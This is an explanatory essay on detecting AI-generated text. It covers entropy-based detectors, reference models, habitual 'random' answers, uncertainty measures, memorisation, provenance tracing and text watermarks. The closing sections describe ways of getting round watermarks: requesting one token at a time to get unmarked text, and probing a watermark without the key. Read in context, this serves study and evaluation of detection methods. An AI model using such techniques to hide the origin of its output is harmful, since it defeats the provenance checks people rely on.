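In *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) find that the adjustment for a missing prompt often isn't good enough. They had models continue the openings of human texts, first with no instruction and then with one, such as a request to write a news article. The detectors never saw the instruction. On instructed text from five recent models, Binoculars averaged 0.599 across seven datasets, where guessing would score 0.5. On text from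 the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, it scored 0.436, which means it picked the human text as the machine's more often than it picked the model's.

The reason lies in the denominator. On XSum, a collection of news articles, the text's surprisal stayed about the same when the researchers added an instruction, but the cross-entropy fell. If the surprisal is 2.4 bits and the cross-entropy falls from 3 to 2.5, for instance, the Binoculars score rises from 0.80 to 0.96 and the text looks human. Wang and colleagues trace the fall using the identity

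cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence

The two scoring models' next-token predictions became more certain on some datasets, which lowered the entropy, and more similar to each other on others, which lowered the divergence.

The ChatGPT texts in the 2024 tests also came from prompts, so hidden instructions can't fully explain the difference in results. Wang and colleagues used newer writing models and a much smaller scoring model, with 2 billion parameters. When they let the detectors use the model that had written the text, the two-model methods did best.

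Without that access, the average entropy of one model's predictions along the text scored 0.812, and the paper's new measure, the relative peak prominence rate, scored 0.871. This measure depends on how unevenly the entropy rises and falls from token to token. For each local peak, one looks left and right as far as the nearest higher point (or the start or end of the text), finds the lowest value on each side, and subtracts the higher of these two lows from the peak. The measure is the sum of these differences divided by both the text's length and its average entropy.

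Two five-token texts can have the same average entropy, 1.6 bits, but different scores. If the entropies are 1, 3, 1, 2 and 1, the peaks contribute 2 and 1, and the score is 3/5/1.6 = 0.375. If they are 1.6, 1.8, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.4, the only peak contributes 0.2, and the score is 0.025. The more uneven text is more likely to come from a model. Wang and colleagues suggest that people spread information evenly to help readers, while a model's uncertainty is concentrated at a few words that determine where the text goes next. But the measure scored only 0.563 on answers to biomedical questions, where human writing is full of technical terms and its entropy also fluctuates sharply.

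### Checking a long text against the model's own entropy

A related way to test whether a particular model wrote a text is to compare the text's average surprisal with the average entropy of the model's predictions. The two should nearly match for a long text that the model wrote. The difference between surprisal and entropy at each token typically has a standard deviation of 2 bits, so the gap between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.2 bits after 100 tokens and 0.02 after 10,000.

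Mudumbai and Bell tried this with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in a 2025 version of their paper, written with Avinash Mudireddy. The average surprisal of the model's own texts stayed within two standard deviations of the average entropy. Average surprisal was several standard deviations above the average entropy for a *Harper's Magazine* article and a text by ChatGPT, and several below it for excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby*, because the model had memorized those books' excerpts.

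*A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) attributes a text to the model if the text's average surprisal is within a tolerance t of the average entropy, and proves that the chance of an error shrinks exponentially with the length of the text. Halving t requires about four times as much text to keep the same guarantee against missing text the model wrote.

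The guarantee is very conservative. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.5 nats, the formula requires about 130,000 tokens, the length of a book, to keep the chance of a miss below 5%. Radvand and colleagues report strong results at practical lengths, so the bound is a poor guide to how the test performs on an essay.

Text from another source can also have the same average surprisal under a model as the model's own text. Suppose model A gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. Another writer uses only the first two words, half the time each. That writer's text has an average surprisal under A of ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5 bits, so comparing this with A's entropy can't distinguish the text from A's, even though the third word never appears. The writer's divergence from A (0.5 bits) offsets its lower entropy (1 bit). Radvand and colleagues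 have to assume a minimum gap between the cross-entropy and the entropy to rule this out.

When both distributions are known, the KL divergence sets the pace. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) considers a tester who accepts a fixed rate of false alarms on authentic text. The chance of mistaking n tokens of model text for authentic text then falls roughly as

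exp(−n D) = exp(−n [H(P, Q) − H(P)])

where, in this formula only, P is authentic text and Q is the model. At a divergence of 0.05 nats per token, every additional 100 tokens multiply the chance of a mistake by e⁻⁵, or about 0.007. A model that matched human writing exactly would have a divergence of zero, and no amount of text would give it away.

### Choosing the reference model

Researchers can judge a detector's choice of scoring models by how many texts it classifies correctly, but they have no such check on the choice of reference model for the split into prompt, weights and chance, because changing the reference model changes what the split measures. The table uses the Ouagadougou example again, with R(y) fixed at 2⁻¹⁶ throughout.

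| What R represents | R(y given x) | Random variation | Model-supplied | Prompt-supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reader choosing among 64 cities | 1/64 | 0.03 | 5.97 | 10 |
| A reader fairly sure of a wrong city | 1/1,024 | 0.03 | 9.97 | 6 |
| A base model that has the fact | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 15.93 |
| The generating model itself | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0 | 15.97 |

Random variation is the same in every row because it depends only on P, but the boundary between the other two parts moves by almost 10 bits depending on the reference model. So readers can't interpret a claim that the weights supplied 40% of a text's information unless they know which reference model was used.

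The base model behind an assistant is a convenient choice if the question is what post-training added. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) uses this comparison as a detector. Solving the RLHF formula for the reward gives

reward = β ln [P(y|x) / R(y|x)] + β ln Z

with R as the starting model. Apart from the constants, this is the middle term of the three-part equation. Text with a high ratio is the kind that post-training made more likely, and a released pair of base and instruction-trained models is enough to calculate it. In Wang and colleagues' tests this detector averaged 0.761, better than Binoculars but below plain entropy.

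The base model would be a poor stand-in for the sister. It was trained on much of the internet and may well have learned the fact about the temple in Évora, so the calculation would show almost no information reaching her from the weights. A small model with little factual knowledge might be closer, but it is also worse than she is at grammar and at following an argument, and everything it fails to predict for those reasons would count as content from the larger model.

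We also have to choose R(y), because every reader has some expectations before reading a message. If the sister knows that a travel tip is coming, R(y) is her probability of the answer given that knowledge. Suppose someone expecting the name of a capital already gives Ouagadougou a probability of 2⁻⁸. With R(y|x) at 1/64, the question then supplies 2 bits instead of 10, while the other two parts stay the same.

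A smaller problem arises when models tokenize text differently. The split is still valid if it uses the probability of the whole text, but Binoculars compares its two models' predictions token by token, so they must share a tokenizer.

### When the probabilities are hidden

Anyone can run an open model as R, but P is often a commercial model. According to Radvand and colleagues, OpenAI's Chat Completions service, Cohere and some Gemini models provide token probabilities, while Anthropic's Claude service doesn't. Without them, P can still be estimated for short answers by repeating the prompt. In the earlier example, 12 of 20 answers gave 1915 as the year the museum opened, so P is about 0.6. If an open reference model gives that year a probability of 1/100 after the same prompt, random variation supplies 0.74 bits and the weights supply 5.91. Twenty draws leave P uncertain, anywhere from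 about 0.38 to 0.82, but because the split depends on the logarithm of P, the weights' share only ranges from 5.2 to 6.4 bits.

Counting doesn't work for a long answer because the model will probably never produce the same one twice. Radvand and colleagues instead estimate each token's probability by asking the model to continue from that point many times. In most settings, about 1,000 samples per position gave results close to those from exact probabilities. A 500-token text would need about half a million requests at that rate. The method also needs a model that continues directly from the text so far, without hidden reasoning, which would change the probabilities.

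Xie and colleagues used Llama-3 in place of P, which takes less compute and was good enough for their ranking. In the three-part split, however, using the reference model as both the reference and P would set the model-supplied content to zero, and using a third model in place of P would measure that model's content instead of P's.

### Style as content

The split applies to exact strings, so it counts habits of phrasing as model-supplied content. If the assistant opens nine answers out of ten with the same sentence, and the reference model gives that sentence a probability of 2⁻¹² after the prompt, the sentence adds 11.85 bits of model-supplied content when it appears, about twice as much as the name of the capital. Small preferences in wording also add up over an essay. If the generating model's phrasing adds 0.3 bits per token, 500 tokens contain 150 bits of style, which can be more than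 the facts the reader wanted contribute.

Xie and colleagues checked how style affects their ratio by adding instructions to write informally, formally, vividly or like an objective news report. The results hardly changed. This is evidence for their ranking, but it doesn't show that a comparison between two models would be as stable, because the test put the style in the prompt and their formula has no middle term for the model's own style.

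One remedy is to choose a reference model that writes like the generating model but lacks its knowledge, though such pairs are hard to find. Another is to group outputs by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and let y stand for "the answer is Ouagadougou" in any wording. The cheerful opening then no longer counts. But R also has to give a probability to the whole group, and estimating that by sampling is slow for unlikely answers. If the probability is 2⁻¹⁶, it takes almost 200,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. For short answers, it is easier to give both models the same opening, such as "The capital is", and score only the next word. A long text has no such fixed sentence to complete, so its style and facts are still counted together.

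## Testing whether stable content is knowledge, habit or copied text

When a model names the capital of Burkina Faso, or gives its usual answer to a request for a random name, the split in bits counts the answer as model-supplied content. Both answers come back nearly every time we repeat the prompt, so repetition can't separate knowledge from habit. An error that many models share or a passage copied from the training text can be just as stable. To tell these apart, we have to change something other than the random draw, such as the question or the model.

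### Asking for an arbitrary choice

When a question gives no reason to prefer one answer, an answer the model keeps giving must be a habit. The test is to ask for the same arbitrary choice many times, in separate conversations. In *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for a randomly selected male name. With the plainest prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 answered "Marcus" in all 100 tries. At 95% confidence, the probability of all other names combined was below about 3%.

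Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose more varied names, most often Marcus, James and Michael for men. Smith then told the models to imagine all the names in human history as a flat, uniform distribution and pick from it. Sonnet 4.5 switched to Hiroshi and Henrik for men and, in one version of the test, answered "Amara" for women 105 times out of 105. The instruction to choose more evenly made its choices less varied, lowering their entropy from 3.9 to 3.1 bits.

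Putting random text in the prompt usually made the names more varied. The most effective addition, a few ordinary English words, raised the number of different names across all the models from 288 to nearly 800. But Opus 4.5 still answered "Marcus" 111 times out of 111 when each prompt began with a different string of 32 random characters.

The random text has to come from outside the model. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) collected 16,000 characters of supposedly random strings from each of several models, and every model overused some characters. A model's statement that it is choosing at random is also unreliable. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), two models that said they were choosing at random scored between 65% and 98% on a measure where random choice would give about 50%.

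Habits can also depend on the language of the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi-K2.5 chose whole numbers from −10 to 10 almost evenly in English, but its choices collapsed completely in Chinese. A fact such as the capital of Burkina Faso is the same in every language, so an answer that changes when someone translates or rewords the question is probably a habit or a guess. An answer that stays the same in translation may still be a habit.

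For ordinary questions, a better test is to change the question so that the right answer changes too. Suppose a model answers in every run that the museum in Évora closes on Mondays. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 small museums closed on Mondays, so a model that always gave that answer would be right 60% of the time without containing any particular museum's closing day. The woman can ask about museums that she knows close on Tuesdays or Sundays. If the model gives the right days, its weights contain facts about individual museums, but if it keeps answering "Mondays", it has only the general pattern.

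### Comparing a model with its base version

Smith suggests that the preference for Marcus comes from the training text, because people who claim to pick at random also choose whatever feels like a default. If so, a base model, which has had no post-training, should show the same kind of preference.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, made this comparison for random whole numbers, using exact probabilities instead of samples. For each number n, Ansari multiplied the probabilities of its tokens by the probability that the model then stops, and added up the results for two ways of writing n (with and without a leading space):

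P(n) = Σ P(tokens of n | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, n)

Without the stopping term, the probability of "1" would include every answer that begins with a 1, such as 17.

In all 15 pairs of models, the post-trained version chose less evenly than its base model. The table shows four of the pairs choosing a number from 1 to 30. The distance is total variation from an even choice, with a maximum of 0.967 here.

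| Model | Distance, base | Distance, post-trained | Top answer, base | Top answer, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The base version of Gemma gave 17 a probability of 0.031, slightly less than an even share, and post-training raised this to 0.9996. In the three-part split, with the base model as the reference, post-training supplied log₂(0.9996/0.031), or about 5 bits. This counts against Smith's explanation, although numbers may behave differently from names.

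Post-trained models differ in which number they give most often. Qwen3-1.7B's base model gave 17 most often, but its post-trained version almost never gives it. Post-trained models are more alike in which numbers they rarely give. For numbers up to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 nearly as often as a uniform random choice would, while the typical post-trained model gave almost none.

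If the base model already gives an answer a high probability, the answer comes from pretraining. If only the post-trained model does, post-training raised the probability. Where developers release the intermediate versions, comparing them can show which stage raised it. Jang and colleagues compared the versions of OLMo-2. Its average distance from the distributions they requested was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning, so each stage of post-training increased the distance.

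Base and post-trained models are hard to compare fairly, because a base model continues text and often doesn't answer requests. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples to continue, and started the post-trained models' replies with "Answer: ". Ansari also had to switch off hidden reasoning in the Qwen3 models. With it on, Qwen3-0.6B begins 99.97% of its outputs with a marker that opens the reasoning, and someone who overlooked this would conclude that post-training had removed every number. A low probability in the base model also doesn't prove that post-training taught a fact, because post-training may only have taught the model to answer the question.

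### When different answers are all correct

Unstable answers don't always indicate ignorance either. "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War" has two right answers. If a model outputs "Royalists" half the time and "Parliamentarians" the other half, its answers have an entropy of 1 bit, but they are all correct.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, measured how much this matters. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, each with one question that had a single right answer, one that had several and one that was too vague to answer. They then tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models. A measure scores 1 if it rates every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one, and 0 if it does no better than chance. All 16 measures did worse on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. The score for semantic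 entropy fell from 0.589 to 0.429. The score for asking the model to state its confidence fell from 0.611, the second best of the 16, to 0.262, the worst.

The remedy is to check each answer separately and add up the probabilities of the correct ones. Goloburda and colleagues cite a finding that when a question has more valid answers, the probability of the top answer is lower, but the total for all valid answers stays about the same. In the Civil War example that total is 1, as we would expect if the model has learned the fact.

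### Uncertainty from ignorance and uncertainty in the subject

Researchers call uncertainty *epistemic* if more knowledge would remove it and *aleatoric* if it is inherent in the subject. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a Swedish lake. Only one continuation of "Vänern is the largest lake in" is right, so a model's uncertainty about what comes next is epistemic. But even a perfectly informed writer could continue "Vänern is" in many ways, so uncertainty there can be aleatoric.

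The true probabilities of the next word are unknown, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in. They took text written after the models' training and found tokens where a small model's entropy was, for example, between 2 and 3 bits. They then ran the same text through a much larger model. They classed the small model's uncertainty as ignorance if the large model's entropy was near zero, and as inherent if the large model was about as uncertain.

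They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses only the small model's internal activations, to predict which class a token belonged to. For Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with the 65-billion version as the stand-in, the probe scored 0.93 and the small model's entropy scored 0.54, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on Wikipedia still scored 0.79 on computer code. These scores leave out borderline tokens, and including them lowered accuracy from the high 80s to about 75%. Even so, a model's activations evidently contain information that the spread of its output probabilities doesn't show about whether a question has a definite answer.

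The method's weakness is that the stand-in model may also lack the fact being tested. If neither model's weights contain the year the Évora museum opened, both will spread their probability over many years, and the method will class a historical fact as inherently uncertain. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Their second method does not need a larger model. They gave the small model a copy of the prompt completed with one of its own top candidates, then repeated the prompt and measured whether the model's entropy fell. The method assumes that a model will repeat the suggested candidate if it lacks a fact, but not if several continuations are acceptable. It scored between 0.68 and 0.71 for the small LLaMA, but only about 0.54 for the Pythia models, no better than using their entropy on the original prompt alone.

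Also in 2024, Yadkori and colleagues applied a similar idea to whole answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to programming, describes it as collecting answers, adding an earlier answer to the prompt, asking again, grouping the answers by meaning, and calculating the mutual information between the earlier and later answers.

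Suppose a model outputs heads half the time when simulating a coin toss, and yes half the time when asked whether a museum opens on Mondays. Both answers have an entropy of 1 bit. Adding an earlier toss to the prompt doesn't change the probability of heads, so the mutual information between the earlier and later tosses is zero. But if the model repeats an earlier answer about the museum 90% of the time, adding that answer to the prompt lowers the entropy of the later one from 1 bit to 0.47, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits.

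This test can fail in both directions. If a model always names the Parliamentarians after "Royalists" appears in its prompt, the mutual information is one bit even though the weights contain both names. An answer that never changes always scores zero, because mutual information can't exceed entropy, so "Ouagadougou", "Marcus" and a consistent mistake all look equally certain.

Later work suggests that these measures perform much worse on ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested six of them, including semantic entropy and Yadkori and colleagues' method. All six predicted errors better on unambiguous questions than on questions like "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?", where both "anagram" and "dyslexia" count as correct. They also cite a proof by Tomov and colleagues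 that measures based on consistency are guaranteed to track ignorance only when the subject itself has no uncertainty.

The measures can't identify the ambiguous questions either. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of such questions, semantic entropy and the mutual information score each reached 0.54 at detecting ambiguity, while classifiers using the model's activations reached 0.71 to 0.73. On a small set of questions with conflicting evidence, though, the classifiers reached only 0.49 to 0.60.

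### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Agreement between several models is weak evidence of knowledge if the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if their errors were random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

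Shared errors make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is right. If two models each answer 80% of such questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on the right answer for 64% of questions and on a wrong one for 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or 1.3%. An agreed answer is therefore wrong 2% of the time. If their accuracy is the same but both are wrong on 12% of questions, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases, they agree on the right answer for 72% of questions and on a wrong one for 7.2%. An agreed answer is then wrong 9% of the time.

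Asking more models is of limited help because they often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models 3,000 questions about the features of writing systems and found 172 on which all four gave the same wrong answer.

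Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with a correlation of 0.77 lowers the mean squared error by 15%, compared with 53% at a correlation of 0.2, if each forecaster's errors are equally large and average zero.

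Using another model as the judge doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that a judge model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. Ahdritz and colleagues' larger model could likewise share errors with the smaller one.

So the final test of knowledge has to come from outside the models. The woman can telephone the museum, and a programmer can run the code. The check must depend on the fact independently of the models and their training text, which rules out a travel page that copied its opening hours from the same outdated guidebook. If the check confirms a stable answer, and the model also gets related questions right where the usual answer would be wrong, the weights very likely contain the fact. If the check contradicts an answer that several models give, the answer is a shared error.

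### How probable a copied passage is

A stable passage may also be stable because the model has memorized it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measure this with an *extraction probability*. They give a model 50 tokens from a book and multiply the probabilities of the next 50:

p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

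The product shrinks fast. Even if the model gives every token a probability of 90%, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the 30-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA had a p of about 35%, so it would reproduce all 50 tokens about once in three tries.

We can judge whether the probability a model gives a passage from a book is too high for ordinary prediction by comparing it with the probability from a model that never trained on the passage. Suppose the first model gives each of the passage's 50 tokens a probability of 0.98, and the second, trained on English text that doesn't include the book, gives each 0.3.

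| | Probability of the passage | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the book | 0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36 | 1.5 |
| Model not trained on the book | 0.3⁵⁰ = 7 × 10⁻²⁷ | 86.9 |

By Morris and colleagues' measure, the difference of 85 bits is how much of this passage the first model has memorized, with the second model as the reference.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues made this kind of comparison using the book *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Llama 3.1, which was trained on the book, gave many passages a probability above their threshold of 0.1%. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, passed the threshold only in four short stretches containing famous quotations, including some from the King James Bible. Its training data probably included those quotations from other sources.

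A model that hasn't trained on a book may also be worse at predicting prose in general. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore keep the model the same and change the text. They gave OLMo 2 the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and of 5,000 similar passages from articles written later. It completed the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the first group and 1.84% of the second, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was predictable wording. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%. A long match is therefore much stronger evidence of copying than a short one.

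Morris and colleagues found that models trained on large datasets complete unseen passages about as often as training passages. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* objects that the training data may have contained near-copies of the unseen passages, and that a negative result from one procedure doesn't invalidate a properly calibrated test.

For whole books, the same team matched each one with a newer book by the same author and removed anything the newer book quoted from older sources. The probability of the most predictable remaining passage became the threshold for counting text as memorized. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this threshold ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, and the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Much of that text would never appear in practice. At a thousand tries a second, it would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to have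 a 95% chance of seeing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹. Passages obtainable within 100,000 tries covered 12.3% of the book.

### Matching outputs to training text

These tests need a suspected source. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for one. The tool compares an output from one of the OLMo models with all 4.6 trillion tokens of that model's training data in about 4.5 seconds. It is fast because it uses a sorted index of every position in the training text, where it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary.

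OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the output that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps those with the rarest tokens, since a match on a common phrase like "at the end of the day" would mean little, and shows up to ten training documents that contain each one. For example, OLMo's output included the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace linked those words to a web page in the training data. It also matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story OLMo generated in the style of Tolkien, to fan fiction about hobbits.

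Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document does not prove what caused the output and is not evidence that the output is true. The model might have produced the sentence about the Space Needle without that page, and a false sentence can match a false web page. For a long match, the extraction probability can show whether the model has memorized the wording, but checking whether the statement is true requires outside evidence.

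Finding no match doesn't rule out copying either. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, so the tool worked well on stretches of 7 tokens but often missed the true source on stretches longer than 15. The search also requires the complete training data, which most developers keep private. For their models, readers can only compare the output with what they find on the public web.

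## When random choices carry content

Splitting an output into prompt, weights and chance treats the random draw as conveying nothing, which is right for some people but not for others. It is right for the sister, because the draw of 0.81 that gave her Évora has nothing to do with her or with Portugal. But someone else might have been able to predict the draw, and the sender might have picked this output from several because she liked the result. The words aren't random to either of them, so no test can separate content from chance for every reader.

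### Readers who hold the seed

If the arithmetic is reproducible, the prompt, weights, settings and seed together determine the text. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a test with 1,000 prompts on two machines with the same type of graphics processor. The raw scores and tokens matched exactly in all 10,000 runs. On another type of processor, the scores differed by about 0.0000001. *LLM-42* (2026) gets reproducible output on busy servers by recomputing recent tokens in fixed-size windows and sending them to the user only after this check.

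In the Portugal example, 1.75 bits of the sister's surprise came from chance. The chain rule shows where these bits go for someone who has the seed:

H(answer | prompt) = I(seed; answer | prompt) + H(answer | prompt, seed)

With the weights and settings fixed, the last term is zero, so all 1.75 bits are information about the seed. A person who already knows the seed finds no random variation in the answer.

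Companies that run a model for others could save money by secretly using a cruder version of it. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to detect this from token choices that look random to an ordinary reader. Someone with a trusted copy of the model and the same seed predicts every token and compares the predictions with what the company sent. Rounding during computation causes a few differences even when the company uses the correct model, but the check detects weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

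### Why everyone else sees chance

Finzi and colleagues prove how much the seed can matter. A *pseudorandom generator* G stretches a seed of k random bits into a longer string of n bits. No fast test may be able to tell its output from true randomness, where "fast" means that the running time is *polynomial*, growing no faster than some fixed power of k. For every such test D,

|Pr[D accepts G(seed)] − Pr[D accepts n random bits]| ≤ ε(k)

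where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1 over any power of k. The Shannon entropy of the generator's output is only k bits, since everything in it follows from the seed. But for an observer limited to polynomial time, the theorem puts the entropy between

n − 2 − nε(k) and n + c

where c is a small constant. Take a seed of 256 bits, an output of a million bits and an ε of one in a billion. The Shannon entropy is 256 bits, while the entropy for the limited observer is at least 999,997. If a fast program could predict the string much better than that, its success would itself be a test that distinguishes the string from true randomness, and by definition no such test exists. The string's epiplexity, the structure that this observer could learn from it, is close to zero.

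The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. They do if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers rely on such functions existing, but nobody has proved that they do.

The theorem also concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular generator is safe. A 32-bit seed has only 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Someone with the prompt, the weights and the settings could use the answer "Évora" to rule out the seven eighths of seeds whose first random number falls outside the range from 0.75 to 0.875. For that person, surprisal measures how much a text reveals about the seed, and a text with a surprisal of 40 bits would usually leave only the true seed.

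### How a watermark steers the draw

A *watermark* for generated text lets chosen people recognize some of the random choices without the seed, the prompt or the model. The developer keeps a secret key and uses it to influence which of several acceptable words the program picks.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. Before choosing each token, the program combines the key with the last four tokens to give every candidate a score of 0 or 1. In the simplest version, it then draws two candidates from the model's usual distribution and keeps the one with the higher score, breaking ties at random. The full method is a knockout tournament with new scores in each round, so three rounds start with eight candidates.

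Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5 and the tournament has one round.

| Score of "grey" | Score of "overcast" | Chance of "grey" | Average score of the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
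| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average of the four cases | | 0.50 | 0.625 |

Averaged over the four cases, "grey" is as likely as it would be without the watermark. But someone with the key can recompute the scores, and those of the chosen words will average 0.625, compared with 0.5 in unmarked text. Over 100 such choices, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the difference is 2.5 standard deviations, rising to 5 over 400 choices.

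The watermark needs words that could have come out differently. With one round, the average score is

0.5 + (1 − Σ p²)/4

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the candidates. Anthropic's example of a choice with only one right answer is the word after "Principia" in the title of Newton's most famous work. If the model gives "Mathematica" a probability of 0.99 and one other word 0.01, the average score is only 0.505. It would take over 60,000 choices like this to provide as much evidence as 100 choices between "grey" and "overcast".

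In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked texts, the detector found 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. On computer code it did little better than guessing, and between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark.

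The watermark changed the prose no more than a different seed would have. In code, the share of correct programs fell by 3.1 percentage points with one model and didn't measurably change with the other. Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the scores, and couldn't test the settings that Google or Anthropic use. In a trial, Google compared about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses, and the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down differed by no more than 0.02%.

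### Watermarks that nobody can detect without the key

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2024), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, show that a watermark can be invisible in a much stricter sense. They write the text as binary digits. If the model gives the next digit a probability p of being 1, the program takes a number u between 0 and 1 that comes from the key, and outputs 1 if u is at most p. This is ordinary sampling, except that someone else knows u. The detector adds up a score for each digit:

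ln(1/u) if the digit is 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0

In text that has nothing to do with the key, every digit scores 1 on average. In marked text, the average total is higher by

ln 2 × H(output | prompt)

This is the entropy measured by repeating the prompt, converted from bits to nats. Every bit of random variation therefore adds 0.69 to the key holder's evidence. If two digits encode the four Portuguese cities, an unmarked answer scores 2 on average and a marked one 3.21, but chance moves the score by about 1.4, so one city name can't show whether the answer is marked. Over 100 such choices, the totals would be about 200 and 321, and chance would move them by only about 14.

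If the program in this simple version used the same numbers for every response, anyone who repeated a prompt would notice that the model gave the same answer each time. Christ and colleagues therefore have the program start each response with truly random draws until the opening is practically unique. The program then combines that opening with the key to produce the remaining numbers. The detector tries each possible opening in turn.

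They call a watermark *undetectable* if no polynomial-time program can distinguish the marked model from the original with more than a negligible advantage, even when the program can send any prompts and adapt them to earlier answers. The quality of the text then can't suffer noticeably, because a noticeable loss would reveal the watermark. Their proof assumes that one-way functions exist, as does the theorem about generators.

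No undetectable scheme can mark an output with very low entropy. Such an output appears so often that people would notice any change in its frequency. The developer can publish the key so that everyone can check texts. The watermark is then no longer undetectable, but the text is just as good for any purpose that doesn't involve the key. If the service lets users specify how a response begins, they can get practically unmarked text by making a separate request for each token.

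SynthID-Text has a weaker guarantee. In the version that Dathathri and colleagues mainly tested, the watermark leaves the distribution of any single response unchanged on average over keys, but makes separate responses somewhat more alike. Someone who repeats a prompt on a watermarked model may therefore slightly underestimate the model's random variation.

Outsiders can try to exploit such side effects. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for signs of the watermark in Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. In the test, a model completes a sentence with one of four words, such as the names of fruits, right after a number. If the output is watermarked, the model should favour the same fruit after a given number in many different sentences. A published version of this test found no sign of a watermark in ten configurations.

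One possible reason is that SynthID-Text leaves a choice unmarked if the tokens just before it have already occurred in the response. If a developer's version also counts tokens in the prompt, copying a number from the prompt turns the watermark off where the test measures it. Desyatirikov confirmed on an open model that this would hide a working watermark. He then redesigned the test so that the prompt showed a 40-digit number with spaces and the model had to write it without them. The share of the most common fruit now varied by 57 percentage points in Fable depending on the last digit, compared with 7 and 12 points in two Claude models that were not yet watermarked.

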